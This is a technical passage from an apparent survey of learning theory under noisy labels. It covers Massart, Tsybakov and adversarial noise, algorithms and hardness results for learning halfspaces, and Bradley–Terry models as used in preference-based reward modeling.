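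Angluin and Laird's formula, which grows with 1/ε², is therefore too pessimistic at high accuracy. Diochnos notes that Laird also proved a bound that grows only with 1/ε. One can obtain a bound of this kind by following the target's lead over a rival with error ε. For each label, the lead changes with probability ε, and a change favors the target with probability at least 1 − η. By a standard Chernoff bound, the probability that the rival has caught up after n labels is at most

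(1 − ε(√(1 − η) − √η)²)ⁿ.

For the million predictors in the table, this reduces the sufficient number of labels to about 920 at η = 0.1, 4,400 at η = 0.3 and 73,500 at η = 0.45. The same numbers hold for Massart noise when these values of η are upper limits on the probability that a label is flipped. As η approaches 1/2, the number still grows as 1/(1 − 2η)².

Massart and Nédélec determined how many labels are needed before a limit η on the flip rate makes a difference. With h = 1 − 2η, the excess disagreement of the best fit is of order √(V/n) as long as the number of labels n is below V/h², and a learner in this range gains nothing from knowing that every flip rate is below the limit. Above V/h², the excess is of order V/(nh), up to a logarithmic factor, and no other method can do better by more than such factors. For V = 10, the change comes at about 250 labels if η = 0.4 and at 25,000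 if η = 0.49.

They also compared a limit on every item's flip rate with a low average flip rate. An earlier bound by Devroye and Lugosi uses only the target's average disagreement rate L and is of order √(LV/n), up to a logarithmic factor. If every item has a flip rate of 25%, V is 10 and n is 100,000, that expression gives an excess of 0.5 percentage points, while V/(nh) gives 0.02 points. A low average alone gives fast convergence only if it is close to zero. The cases that make the earlier bound unavoidable include flip rates arbitrarily close to 1/2, which a limit on every item rules out.

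Tsybakov noise permits such items but limits their share. *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise* (2026) describes it as interpolating between clean labels and the agnostic setting. The version with exponent θ guarantees an excess disagreement of at least (hd)^θ. For classes with finite VC dimension, setting this bound equal to the random variation √(d/n) gives the rates below, up to constants and logarithmic factors.

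| Noise | Excess disagreement | True error d | Labels needed to halve the true error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massart (θ = 1) | 1/n | 1/n | 2 times as many |
| Tsybakov, θ = 1.5 | 1/n^(3/4) | 1/n^(1/2) | 4 times as many |
| Tsybakov, θ = 2 | 1/n^(2/3) | 1/n^(1/3) | 8 times as many |
| No limit near 1/2 | 1/n^(1/2) | no guarantee | no guarantee |

Papers usually report the rates for excess disagreement, which lie between 1/√n and 1/n. The true error can fall much more slowly, because a predictor can be wrong on many near-ties and still disagree with the labels only slightly more often than the target does. These errors do little harm if annotators are split almost evenly because the two responses are about equally good, but they can do a lot if the responses differ greatly in quality and the difference is hard to see.

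Massart noise also helps learners that minimize a smooth loss instead of counting disagreements. Zhong (2025) proved in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* that for smooth losses, including the logistic loss, the bound on excess disagreement generally scales only with the square root of the excess loss. An excess loss of 0.0001 therefore guarantees an excess disagreement of at most about 1%. Under Massart noise, the bound is proportional to the excess loss, so the same loss guarantees at most about 0.01% times a constant that depends on η.

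### When an adversary chooses the errors

Under malicious classification noise, a coin toss decides which labels the adversary controls. The errors may depend on each other, so the calculations for independent labels do not apply directly. Sloan's proof, which Diochnos presents, avoids this problem by starting from a sample with uniform noise, in which every label the adversary controls is wrong. The adversary can then only correct some of these labels.

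Each label the adversary restores gives the target one more match. Any predictor that agrees with the target on that item also gains a match, while any that disagrees loses one, so the target's lead either stays the same or grows by two. If the target matches more labels than every bad predictor under uniform noise, it still does whichever labels the adversary restores. Choosing the predictor that best fits the labels therefore requires no more labels than under uniform noise with the same η, even when η is close to 1/2.

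The argument fails when the adversary can choose which labels to change, as in Diochnos's example of rules that depend only on the number of 1s in a string. The best-fitting rule gives each string the majority label among sampled strings with the same number of 1s. Suppose the strings consist of 100 random bits, the labels are otherwise correct, and the adversary may change 6% of the labels. About 11.8% of the strings contain between 40 and 44 ones. By reversing just over half of the labels in each of these five groups, the adversary changes about 5.9% of the sample and makes the best-fitting rule wrong on about 11.8% of all strings. More labels only make the attack more reliable, because each group is then more likely to contain enough strings.

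However, the damage to the best fit is limited. If the adversary changes a share c of otherwise correct labels, the target disagrees with a share c of the labels in the sample. The best fit disagrees with no more than that, so it differs from the target on at most 2c of the sample. In this example, the adversary nearly reaches that limit.

Under malicious noise, an adversary can replace the item as well as the label, and no learner can succeed once the noise rate exceeds a low threshold. The earlier example of two rules that differ only on a rare item is one case of Kearns and Li's general limit. One rule might accept a response that passes the first nine of ten checks, while the other requires all ten. The rare item is a response that fails only the tenth check.

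Let the rare item have probability ε, which is also the error the learner must stay below. At a noise rate η, honest copies of it make up (1 − η)ε of the data, and the adversary's wrongly labeled copies add a share η. The two labels are equally common when

(1 − η)ε = η, or η = ε/(1 + ε).

The data then look the same whichever rule is correct. A learner that picks the first rule with 99% probability when it is correct will therefore also pick it, wrongly, with 99% probability when the second rule is correct. The limit also applies at higher noise rates, because the adversary can use the extra opportunities to submit honest examples.

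The more accurate a learner must be, the less malicious noise it can tolerate. A learner that needs an error below 10% cannot tolerate noise of 9.1% or more, and one that needs an error below 1% cannot tolerate 0.99% or more.

### Errors that depend on both the item and the clean label

In all these results, each item has a fixed correct label. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, let the correct label vary, as Cheng and colleagues did. The label might vary this way if people with good judgment were split on a question. The target is the more probable clean label, and each item again has two flip rates, one for positive clean labels and one for negative ones. The only restriction is that the two rates sum to at most some ρ < 1 on every item.

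They proved that, for any method and any number of noisy labels, some case leaves the expected error (disagreement with clean labels) at least ρ/16 above the lowest possible. The proof uses three items. Two have clean labels that are certain, and the third has the following probabilities in two possible worlds when ρ = 0.4.

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean labels that are positive | 62.5% | 37.5% |
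| Flip rate of positive labels | 20% | 0% |
| Flip rate of negative labels | 0% | 20% |
| Received labels that are positive | 50% | 50% |

The best prediction for this item is positive in the first world and negative in the second, but the received labels have the same distribution in both. A learner can therefore only guess, and a wrong guess raises the error on the item from 37.5% to 62.5%. With clean labels, a majority vote among 51 would identify the best prediction about 97% of the time.

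No flip rate in this example is above 20%, so a low cap on flip rates does not by itself make the target learnable. The flips can change the majority because the question is already close and they mostly affect one side. If positive and negative labels on each item were flipped at the same rate, below 1/2, the majority label would stay the same and enough labels would reveal it. Im and Grigas credit this result to Menon and colleagues. In comparison data, the example corresponds to a pair of responses where most careful judgments favor the first, but annotators who would have chosen it sometimes switch to the second because it is longer.

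Theorists call the two items whose labels are certain anchor points. They are enough to estimate the flip rates under class-conditional noise, because the same two rates apply to every item. Here they provide no information about the third item. Cheng and colleagues' method supplies that information by obtaining trustworthy labels for uncertain cases.

Im and Grigas also proved an upper bound. The best fit's error exceeds the lowest in its class by at most 3ρ, plus a sampling term that vanishes as the number of labels grows. They conclude that without further assumptions no correction method can improve on the best fit's proportional dependence on ρ. But the constants leave plenty of room for improvement. At ρ = 0.04, the lower bound is 0.25% and the upper bound is 12%. At ρ = 0.4, the upper bound exceeds 100%, so it doesn't limit the error.

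### Pooling data from several populations

Developers often combine labels from several sources, such as different languages, groups of users or subject areas. A single predictor can perform well on average but badly on one source. Hanashiro and colleagues studied how many labels a learner needs to perform well on every source when all the sources share the same target rule. In their setting, each of the k sources has its own distribution of items and its own Massart noise, and the learner may return a different predictor for each source.

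Earlier work had shown that about (V + k)/ε clean labels suffice, so an additional source requires few extra labels. In the agnostic setting, the number is about (V + k)/ε². Hanashiro and colleagues proved that (V + k)/ε labels are not enough under Massart noise, even if every item in every source has a known flip rate of 25%, although Massart noise does permit fast rates for a single source.

Their method pools the sources and finds the predictor that best fits the mixture. The same limit on the flip rate holds for the mixture because the sources share a target. If the average excess disagreement is small enough, the predictor must work well on at least half of the sources. The learner tests the predictor on each source, sets aside those where it succeeds, and repeats with the rest. For k sources, this takes about log₂ k rounds.

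The tests take the most labels. The fast rate came from comparing a predictor with the target on the same labels, which canceled out most of the random variation. A learner testing a predictor does not have the target, so it has to distinguish a disagreement rate of 25% from one of 25% + ε, which takes about 1/ε² labels per source. Alternatively, it can learn a separate predictor for each source, which takes about V/ε labels per source. The table compares these options for k = 20 and ε = 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

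| Approach | V = 50 | V = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate learning, kV/ε | 100,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Pooling and testing, V/ε + k/ε² | 205,000 | 300,000 |
| Rate for clean labels, (V + k)/ε | 7,000 | 102,000 |

At a constant noise rate, no method can need fewer labels than the smaller of the counts in the first two rows, apart from the ignored factors. Pooling saves labels for complex classes, with V well above 1/ε, but for simple ones separate learning needs no more labels than pooling and sometimes fewer. Either way, a developer who wants a guarantee for every population needs a substantial number of labels from each.

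The noise levels in the different sources are usually unknown. If the learner must come within ε of the target's actual disagreement rate on each source, it needs at least about k√V/ε labels. For ε = 0.01, this exceeds the number needed for testing once V is above about 10,000. The extra labels are needed because flip rates vary between items, which can make a source with a bad predictor look like one with noisier labels. Uniform and Massart noise require similar numbers of labels with a single source, but Massart noise requires strictly more with several sources whose noise levels are unknown. Hanashiro and colleagues leave open whether this goal requires as many as kV/ε labels, which would make pooling useless in the worst case.

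All these rates assume the populations agree on the target. If two groups prefer different responses to the same prompt, no shared rule is correct for both, and the pooled labels can have a flip rate above 1/2 relative to one group's preferences.

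## Proofs about what can be learned in reasonable time

Picking the predictor that disagrees with the fewest labels takes few labels, but it can take an enormous amount of computing. The standard test case is the *halfspace*, a rule that gives each feature of an item a weight, adds up the weighted features and compares the sum with a threshold:

f(x) = sign(w·x − θ).

Here w·x is the weighted sum, θ is the threshold, and the two labels are +1 and −1. If a response's reward is a weighted sum of features such as fluency and accuracy, the better response in a pair has the larger sum. The target is then a halfspace with θ = 0 whose inputs are the differences between the two responses' feature values. Halfspaces of this kind can split 1,000 items with 50 features in about 10^84 ways, so no computer can check them all.

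If every label is correct, linear programming finds a halfspace that fits them all in polynomial time. With wrong labels there is usually no perfect fit, and finding the halfspace that fits the most labels is NP-hard, meaning a fast method would also solve thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. A noise model can make the task easier by ruling out the worst error patterns. The table shows what polynomial-time algorithms can guarantee when the items may have any distribution.

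| Noise | Disagreement rate of the best halfspace | Rate that fast algorithms guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | ε |
| Uniform | η | η + ε |
| Massart | the average of η(x), at most η | η + ε |
| Agnostic | OPT | about 1/2 |

Avrim Blum, Alan Frieze, Ravi Kannan and Santosh Vempala solved the uniform case in 1996. The Massart case stayed open for three decades. Sloan asked about it in 1988 for disjunctions, which are simple halfspaces that are positive whenever an item has at least one of several features. Edith Cohen asked about it for all halfspaces in 1997. In a 2003 tutorial, Blum pointed out that even with 1% Massart noise, no known fast algorithm reached a disagreement rate of 49%, one point better than a coin toss. Diakonikolas and colleagues resolved all three questions in 2019 with an algorithm that reaches a disagreement rate of η + ε.

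The agnostic case is much harder. Amit Daniely showed in 2016 that, under an assumption about random logical formulas, no polynomial-time algorithm does noticeably better than guessing, even when some halfspace fits almost all the labels.

### Correcting for a constant flip rate

The number of disagreements is hard to minimize because it jumps whenever the boundary crosses an item. Practical methods replace it with a convex loss, such as the logistic loss. A convex loss has a bowl-shaped graph, so an algorithm that keeps moving downhill reaches the lowest point.

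Diakonikolas and colleagues use a convex loss with an adjustable allowance for noise, the *leaky loss*. A label that contradicts the prediction costs (1 − λ)|w·x|, and a label that agrees with it earns a bonus of λ|w·x|, with λ between 0 and 1/2. Let e(x) be the probability that the label contradicts the prediction. The expected loss on the item is then

e(x)(1 − λ)|w·x| − (1 − e(x))λ|w·x| = (e(x) − λ)|w·x|.

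When a prediction is correct, e(x) equals η(x), and when it is wrong, e(x) equals 1 − η(x). Under uniform noise, the learner can set λ = η. Correct predictions then add nothing to the expected loss and wrong ones add (1 − 2η)|w·x|, so the target has the lowest possible loss, which is zero.

Setting all weights to zero would also give a loss of zero. To rule this out, Diakonikolas and colleagues raise λ slightly above η and add small random perturbations to the items. They prove that minimizing the resulting loss is enough to learn under uniform noise if there is a *margin* γ, meaning that no item lies within distance γ of the target's boundary when the items are scaled to length at most 1 and the target's weights to length 1.

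The correction works because, for any function g of the item, uniform noise shrinks the average of label times g(x) by the same factor, 1 − 2η. Dividing by that factor recovers the clean average. Under Massart noise, the factor 1 − 2η(x) can differ from item to item, so dividing by a single number cannot recover every clean average.

### When the flip rate varies

A made-up set of comparisons shows what goes wrong. Each comparison has two features, which measure how much more fluent and how much more accurate the first response is than the second. The target weights fluency at 0.28 and accuracy at 0.96, and the first response is always better.

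| Group | Share of pairs | Fluency difference | Accuracy difference | Flip rate | Score from the target | Score from the leaky loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 40% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.90 |
| Subtle | 60% | −0.06 | 0.08 | 20% | 0.06 | −0.02 |

With λ = 0.2 and weights of length at most 1, the leaky loss is lowest at weights of about 0.90 for fluency and 0.44 for accuracy. These weights rank every subtle pair in the wrong order, so they are wrong on 60% of the items. They have the lowest loss because the clear pairs have no noise. Each correct label on a clear pair reduces the loss by an amount that grows with the score, and shifting weight to fluency triples that score. The subtle pairs are so close to the new boundary that misclassifying them adds little to the loss. No other λ up to 1/2 yields weights that classify the subtle pairs correctly. If annotators also made errors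 on 20% of the clear pairs, the reduction in loss from those pairs would disappear and the target would again have the lowest loss.

Items that are spread out evenly are no protection against this. Awasthi, Balcan and colleagues (2015), in *Efficient Learning of Linear Separators under Bounded Noise*, studied items whose features point in all directions equally often. Their target depends only on the sign of the first feature. Labels have a flip rate of η where the first two features have opposite signs and are otherwise correct. A classic method, averaging, multiplies each item by its label and uses the mean as the weights. In this case, it tilts the boundary by

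arctan(η/(1 − η)),

which is 14° at η = 0.2. The tilted boundary misclassifies 7.8% of the items, and more labels do not help. Here too, raising the flip rate to 20% everywhere would remove the tilt.

The logistic loss fails on the same example. At the correct weights, or any positive multiple of them, its slope in the direction of the tilt is −η/2 times the average absolute value of the second feature. The slope would be zero at a minimum, so the loss is lowest at other weights. Awasthi and colleagues proved a similar result for the hinge loss, another common convex loss. For any positive limit on the flip rate, there is a case with evenly spread items in which the halfspace with the lowest hinge loss is not the target.

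Theorem 3.1 of Diakonikolas and colleagues is more general. For any decreasing convex loss and any small enough margin γ, it asserts that there are items on which the loss-minimizing halfspace misclassifies a share of at least

min(η/(8γ), 1/2).

With η = 0.1 and γ = 0.025, that is half of them. As in the fluency example, a convex loss weighs items by their distance from the boundary, so minimizing it can produce errors on many nearby items in exchange for a lower loss on distant ones.

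But the printed proof has a gap. It divides losses into two kinds by how much more steeply they change for wrong predictions than for right ones. For the first kind, the weight vector given as the minimum is not one, because shortening it lowers the loss. The argument for the second kind is sound, but it uses only clean labels, and the failure comes from the limit on the length of the weights. The failures of the leaky loss, averaging and the logistic loss described above do not depend on this proof.

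### An algorithm that settles the distant items first

The 2019 algorithm still minimizes the leaky loss, but uses the resulting weights only on items far from the boundary. It sets λ = η + ε. The target then has a negative loss, because e(x) = η(x) is below λ on every item. Gradient descent can therefore find weights with a negative loss, although they may be as bad as the weights in the fluency example.

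Any weights with a negative loss must be accurate on some identifiable set of items. The loss is an average of e(x) − λ, with each item counted in proportion to its distance from the boundary, |w·x|. Adding together the sets of items beyond distance T, for every T from 0 to 1, gives this same weighting. If the disagreement rate were λ or more in each of these sets, the loss could not be negative. So for at least one T, the items beyond T have a disagreement rate below η + ε.

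When there is a margin, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Minimize the leaky loss on all items that do not yet have a final prediction.
2. Use fresh labels to find the distance T beyond which the disagreement rate is lowest, considering only values of T that leave at least a share γε of these items beyond it.
3. Make the predictions beyond T final and set those items aside.
4. Repeat with the remaining items until they make up less than a share ε of the total.

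In the fluency example, the first round produces the bad weights. But the clear pairs are 0.90 from the boundary and the subtle ones 0.02, so a threshold between these values separates them. The algorithm keeps its correct predictions for the clear pairs. Only the subtle pairs remain in the second round, and they all have the same flip rate, so the leaky loss works. The final predictions disagree with 12% of the labels, the same as the target.

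The algorithm runs for at most 1/(γε) rounds, up to a logarithmic factor. It outputs a list of halfspaces, each with its own threshold, and a new item gets its prediction from the first one that places it far enough from the boundary. When there is no margin, the algorithm first removes outliers and rescales the features in each round. Its running time is then polynomial in the number of features, 1/ε and the number of bits needed to write down an item.

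This method depends on the limit η applying to every item's flip rate. The flip rate among the remaining items is then at most η, whichever items the early rounds remove. If the limit applied only to the average, removing items could push the rate among the rest above η. In the earlier dataset of 1,000 comparisons, removing the easy and hard ones would raise the average flip rate from 19.5% to 80%.

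### The distance between η and the best possible result

Under uniform noise, an error rate of η + ε is within ε of the best possible, because the target itself disagrees with a share η of the labels. Under Massart noise, it can be far from optimal. For example, if 99% of items have clean labels and 1% have a flip rate of 40%, the target disagrees with only 0.4% of the labels. Because of that noisy 1%, however, the algorithm guarantees only an error rate of about 40% across all items.

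Later algorithms improved in other ways, but none brought the general guarantee substantially below η. In 2020, Chen, Koehler, Moitra and Yau found an algorithm that returns a single halfspace instead of a list. In 2021, another group showed how to reach η + ε for any class of rules, given a method that does slightly better than guessing.

Diakonikolas and Kane (2021), in *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, proved that a large family of algorithms, called *statistical-query* algorithms, cannot do much better than the 2019 algorithm. A statistical-query algorithm uses averages, such as the average of the label times some feature, each given with a small error, rather than individual examples. The 2019 algorithm can work this way, as can nearly all known methods for learning classification rules. The main exception is Gaussian elimination, the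 schoolbook method for solving systems of equations.

For m features, they showed that no efficient statistical-query algorithm can guarantee a disagreement rate below some constant fraction of η, even if the best halfspace has a rate of only

OPT = 2^(−(log m)^c), for any constant c between 0 and 1.

As m grows, this rate falls faster than any fixed power of 1/log m. When η is close to 1/2, the lower bound is close to η. Nasser and Tiegel proved in 2022 that η is the exact limit for such algorithms.

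In the hard cases, items with positive and negative labels differ along one hidden direction among many, but their means, variances and many higher-order averages nearly match those of random Gaussian data. An algorithm that uses only averages therefore learns almost nothing about that direction. The rule that separates the classes is a polynomial in the original features, and it becomes a halfspace once products of those features are added as features.

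If OPT is far below 1/m, the problem is easy again, because a sample large enough to learn from probably contains no errors, and linear programming can find a halfspace that fits it.

### Hardness based on cryptography

The statistical-query bounds need no unproven assumption, but they do not apply to algorithms that use individual examples in other ways. *Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2022) covers all polynomial-time algorithms by assuming that a problem from cryptography, *learning with errors* (LWE), is hard. In LWE, there is a secret vector s of n whole numbers. A solver receives random vectors x, each with a number y, and must tell whether the y values are x·s plus small random errors or are completely random. All arithmetic is done modulo some number q.

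The proof turns LWE samples into labeled examples. If the samples contain a secret, the labels follow a halfspace with a little Massart noise. If the samples are random, the labels are almost independent of the items, so no predictor can do well. Running a sufficiently good learner on these examples and checking its predictions on new ones would tell the two cases apart. A polynomial-time learner whose error was a small enough fraction of η would thus solve LWE faster than cryptographers believe possible. This holds even when η is a small constant and OPT is nearly as low as 1/m.

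The precise assumption is that no algorithm solves LWE in time 2^(n^(1−c)) for any constant c > 0. This assumption became worth rechecking in November 2026, when Anthropic published a quantum attack on lattice problems, the family that includes LWE. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a review by a group of cryptographers, the attack works on certain structured lattices, including some versions of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE. These variants give the vectors an algebraic pattern, which makes cryptographic keys smaller.

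The hardness proof for halfspaces uses plain LWE, where the vectors have no such pattern. CIRG reports that Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices and no better attack by ordinary computers on either type of lattice. Other results in the same release strengthened the theoretical case for unstructured lattices. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026), written hours before the release, also described generic LWE as apparently still unbroken. Even a fast quantum attack on plain LWE would leave open whether an ordinary computer could learn these halfspaces.

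CIRG also mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that follow from the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long the logic problem 3-SAT takes to solve. These attacks run on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time. A similar attack on plain LWE would contradict the assumption only if it were fast enough, and a running time of 2^(n/log n), for example, would be too slow. The November results therefore do not undermine the lower bound for Massart noise, and the statistical-query bounds do not depend on lattices.

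### What assumptions about the items can achieve

The hardness results involve specially constructed distributions of items. For more regular distributions, fast algorithms can come as close to the target as desired. Awasthi and colleagues gave the first such algorithm, for items distributed uniformly over a ball. It repeatedly minimizes the hinge loss in a narrow band around its current boundary and then narrows the band. As in the 2019 algorithm, focusing on part of the data is safe because the limit on the flip rate holds there too. But their proof covers only flip rates below about two in a million.

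*Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise Under Structured Distributions* (Diakonikolas, Tzamos and colleagues, 2020) removed that restriction. Its method works for any η below 1/2 and a broad family of distributions, including all *log-concave* ones once the features are centered and rescaled. Log-concave distributions have a single peak and thin tails, as a Gaussian does. The method replaces the convex loss with a smoothed count of disagreements, so an item far from the boundary counts about as much as one at moderate distance, instead of counting more the farther away it is. The smoothed count isn't convex and could in principle have misleading low points, but the researchers proved that, for these distributions, any point where the slope is nearly zero gives a halfspace close to the target.

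The conditions exclude features that take only a few values, such as whether a response contains a citation. The result also requires a threshold of θ = 0. For other thresholds, learning can be slow even when the items are Gaussian. The best known algorithm takes about d^(log(1/ε)) time for d features, and a statistical-query lower bound matches it. Comparisons satisfy θ = 0 when the reward is a weighted sum of features, because swapping the responses reverses both the feature differences and the target.

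A margin is a weaker kind of assumption, and it mainly reduces the number of labels needed to reach η + ε. *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin* (Chandrasekaran, Kontonis and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Perspectron, which processes one example at a time. Each label moves the weights toward classifying the item as labeled. A label that contradicts the current prediction moves them (1 − η)/η times as far as one that agrees, which is four times as far at η = 0.2. The Perspectron divides each step by |w·x| + γ. This largely cancels the factor |w·x| that gave distant items more influence on the leaky loss, and γ prevents items very near the boundary from causing huge steps.

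The table compares the sample sizes at γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The figure for clean labels comes from *A Near-optimal Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2025).

| Setting | Formula | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Clean labels | 1/(γ²ε) | 2,000 |
| Uniform noise, best known | 1/(γ²ε²) | 40,000 |
| Massart noise, 2019 algorithm | 1/(γ³ε⁵) | 3.2 billion |
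| Massart noise, 2020 algorithm | 1/(γ⁴ε³) | 80 million |
| Massart noise, Perspectron | 1/(γ²ε²) | 40,000 |

By this measure, Massart noise is no harder than uniform noise, although η + ε may be far from the best possible result.

### Testing the assumptions

A developer rarely knows whether the items are Gaussian or whether every flip rate is below 1/2, and an algorithm whose assumptions fail may return a bad predictor without warning. In *testable learning*, which Rubinfeld and Vasilyan introduced in 2023, the algorithm either rejects the data or returns a predictor. If it accepts, the predictor's disagreement rate must be within ε of the best in the class with high probability, whether or not the assumptions hold. If they do hold, the algorithm must accept with high probability, so it cannot simply reject everything.

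The original framework tested only the distribution of items. In 2025, Goel, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan extended it to test the noise too, for Gaussian items, Massart noise and halfspaces with θ = 0. Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues (2026) handled arbitrary thresholds in *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise*.

Their algorithm first finds a candidate halfspace with an ordinary learner and cuts the space into thin strips parallel to its boundary. It then checks whether each strip contains about as many items as a Gaussian distribution would put there, and whether simple averages within the strip match the Gaussian's. Finally, it checks the labels. If the candidate is the target and the noise is Massart, the labels that agree with the candidate must outnumber those that disagree in every region, by at least a fraction 1 − 2η of the items there. Checking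 every region would take too long, so the algorithm uses low-degree polynomials to approximate the regions where a better halfspace could differ from the candidate.

Testing increases the running time from polynomial in 1/(1 − 2η), for θ = 0, to one in which the number of features d has an exponent of about 1/(1 − 2η)². A statistical-query lower bound suggests that this increase is unavoidable. The squared term is 1.6 at η = 0.1 and 25 at η = 0.4.

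A successful test cannot show that the annotators are right, because its only information about the target comes from their labels. If a clear majority of annotators always ranks fluency above accuracy, and this preference follows a halfspace, the test can accept a predictor that reproduces it.

### Models with more freedom than a halfspace

Neural networks can represent far more rules than a halfspace can, and this removes one cause of failure. Suppose a model is flexible enough to give every item its own score s, where a positive score favors the target. As with reward gaps, the average logistic loss on an item is lowest when σ(s) equals the share of labels that match the target, 1 − η(x). The best score is therefore

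s = log((1 − η(x))/η(x)).

This score is positive whenever η(x) is below 1/2. Under Massart noise, a model that minimizes the logistic loss on each item therefore predicts the majority label, which is the target. Differences in the flip rate change only the model's confidence. In the dataset of 1,000 comparisons, the best score is 2.9 on the easy ones, where the flip rate is 5%, and 0.4 on the hard ones, where it is 40%.

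In the example with the tilted boundary, the ideal score is 1.4 throughout the noisy regions and unlimited in the clean ones. A halfspace's score can only grow in proportion to the distance from its boundary, so it cannot match this pattern, and the best fit has a tilted boundary. The logistic loss fails in this example because the class of predictors is too restricted.

The hardness results apply to flexible models too, because they cover learners that may return any predictor they can evaluate quickly, including a neural network. Besides flexibility, a model needs enough labels to estimate how annotators would vote on items it has not seen, and a training procedure that reaches a low loss. If the LWE assumption holds, then for some distributions of items no polynomial-time training procedure can bring the disagreement rate far below η. Those distributions are artificial, and the proofs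 do not show whether prompts and responses resemble them.

On the misleading comparisons, the best score is −1.4, so an unconstrained model with unlimited labels would favor the worse response. It would do so more confidently than it favors the better response on the hard pairs.

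## Proofs about comparisons under uneven noise

As noted earlier, the Bradley–Terry model implies a flip rate that depends on the reward gap g between the two responses:

η = 1/(1 + e^|g|).

Ordinary preference training therefore already assumes uneven noise, in one particular form.

### Bradley–Terry among the noise models

Under Bradley–Terry, setting one limit on the flip rate for all comparisons is equivalent to requiring a minimum gap between the two options' scores. A limit of 0.4 holds if every gap is at least 0.41, and a limit of 0.49 holds if every gap is at least 0.04. The model is Massart noise only when such a minimum exists.

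Without a minimum gap, the noise resembles Tsybakov noise. If the gaps are spread evenly between 0 and 4, about 10% of pairs have a flip rate of 0.4 or more, and about 1% have a rate of 0.49 or more. The Tsybakov inequality then holds with α = 1/2 and A slightly above 2. *Noise-tolerant, Reliable Active Classification with Comparison Queries* (Hopkins, Kane and colleagues, 2020) defines Tsybakov noise directly for comparisons. For close pairs, the probability of a correct answer must exceed 1/2 by |g|^(κ−1), up to constant factors. Bradley–Terry fits this definition with κ = 2, because its probability of a correct answer exceeds 1/2 by about |g|/4 for such pairs.

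The Bradley-Terry model cannot represent a confident mistake that annotators share. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, describe its assumptions about annotators. Every response has a fixed true reward. Each annotator adds a personal bias to each response's reward and picks the response with the higher total. If the difference between the two biases follows a standard logistic distribution, the share of annotators who pick A is exactly σ(r(A) − r(B)). That distribution is centered on zero, so biases in opposite directions balance out.

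Suppose instead that all annotators also share a preference for length, which adds 2 to the value they give the longer response. If the shorter response is better by 1, they value it 1 less than the longer one, and 73% of them choose the longer response. The labels can still follow a Bradley–Terry model perfectly, but the model's rewards are then quality plus the length bonus. A good fit is therefore no evidence that the majority chose the better response.

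In this account, labels are random only because the annotator is chosen at random. The same person would always give the same answer, so a second label helps only if it comes from someone else.

The size of a fitted gap also depends on the assumed shape of the noise, which is logistic in Bradley–Terry and Gaussian in Louis Thurstone's 1927 model. Under Bradley–Terry, votes of 73% and 99.9% correspond to gaps of 1 and 6.9. Under Thurstone's model, the larger gap is only 5 times the smaller. If annotators never made mistakes, comparisons would reveal the order of the responses but not the size of the gaps. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) calls an algorithm's reliance on noise with such a specific structure "an undesirable crutch". Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model needs only the right order, which is enough for picking the best of several responses.

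### The margin condition

Misordering two nearly equal responses costs little. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, therefore study *regret*, the average true reward lost by choosing the response with the highest estimated reward for each prompt. Their margin condition concerns the best response a* and any alternative a′:

P(p(a*, a′) − 1/2 ≤ t) ≤ c · t^(α/(1−α)) for every t between 0 and 1/2.

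Here p(a*, a′) is the probability that an annotator prefers the best response a* to a′, and the outer probability is over prompts. The constant c is positive, and α lies between 0 and 1. Since the flip rate is 1 − p, this is the Tsybakov inequality restricted to pairs that include the best response. It doesn't limit how close two other responses can be.

Let D be the mean squared error of the estimated rewards. Luo and colleagues prove that regret is at most a constant times D^(1/(3−2α)) under the margin condition, and a constant times D^(1/3) without it. Both exponents follow from splitting the prompts at some reward gap t between the best response and the chosen one. Mistakes with a smaller gap lose at most t in reward each and, under the margin condition, affect a share of about t^(α/(1−α)) of the prompts. A mistake with a larger gap requires an estimation error of about t or more, which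 can happen on at most a share D/t² of the prompts, up to a constant. Choosing t to balance the two groups' contributions to regret gives the exponents.

These bounds can be improved. The chosen response has at least as high an estimated reward as the best one, so the loss on a prompt is at most the sum of the errors in those two estimates. Averaging over prompts bounds the regret by a constant times D^(1/2), without a margin condition. Applying the same argument to the mistakes with a larger gap replaces D/t² with D/t and improves the exponent under the margin condition to 1/(2 − α). The table shows how much each bound falls when D falls by a factor of 100.

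| α | Exponent in Luo and colleagues | Bound falls by a factor of | Exponent from the shorter argument | Bound falls by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | 1/3 | 4.6 | 1/2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1/2 | 10 | 2/3 | 22 |
| 0.8 | 0.71 | 27 | 0.83 | 46 |
| Near 1 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |

Clear preferences speed up learning in both versions, but for α below 1/2, the published bound with the margin condition is weaker than the simple bound without it.

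Luo and colleagues use "clear preferences" to mean that few votes involving the best response are close and that the majority favors that response. The formula contains no absolute value, so a prompt on which most annotators reject the best response counts against the bound at every t. The share of such prompts must therefore vanish as t approaches zero. The paper's comparison models already assume that the majority favors the best response, since a higher reward always means a vote share above 1/2.

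Luo and colleagues think the condition can be checked by estimating winning probabilities. As in the dataset of 1,000 comparisons, however, a lopsided vote does not show that the majority is right. *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* (Kong and Yang, 2023) makes a similar assumption about a human teacher who rates single actions as good or bad. An expert who is right at least 80% of the time satisfies its version of Massart noise with a margin of 0.3. Like Massart and Nédélec, Kong and Yang define the correct rating as the more probable one.

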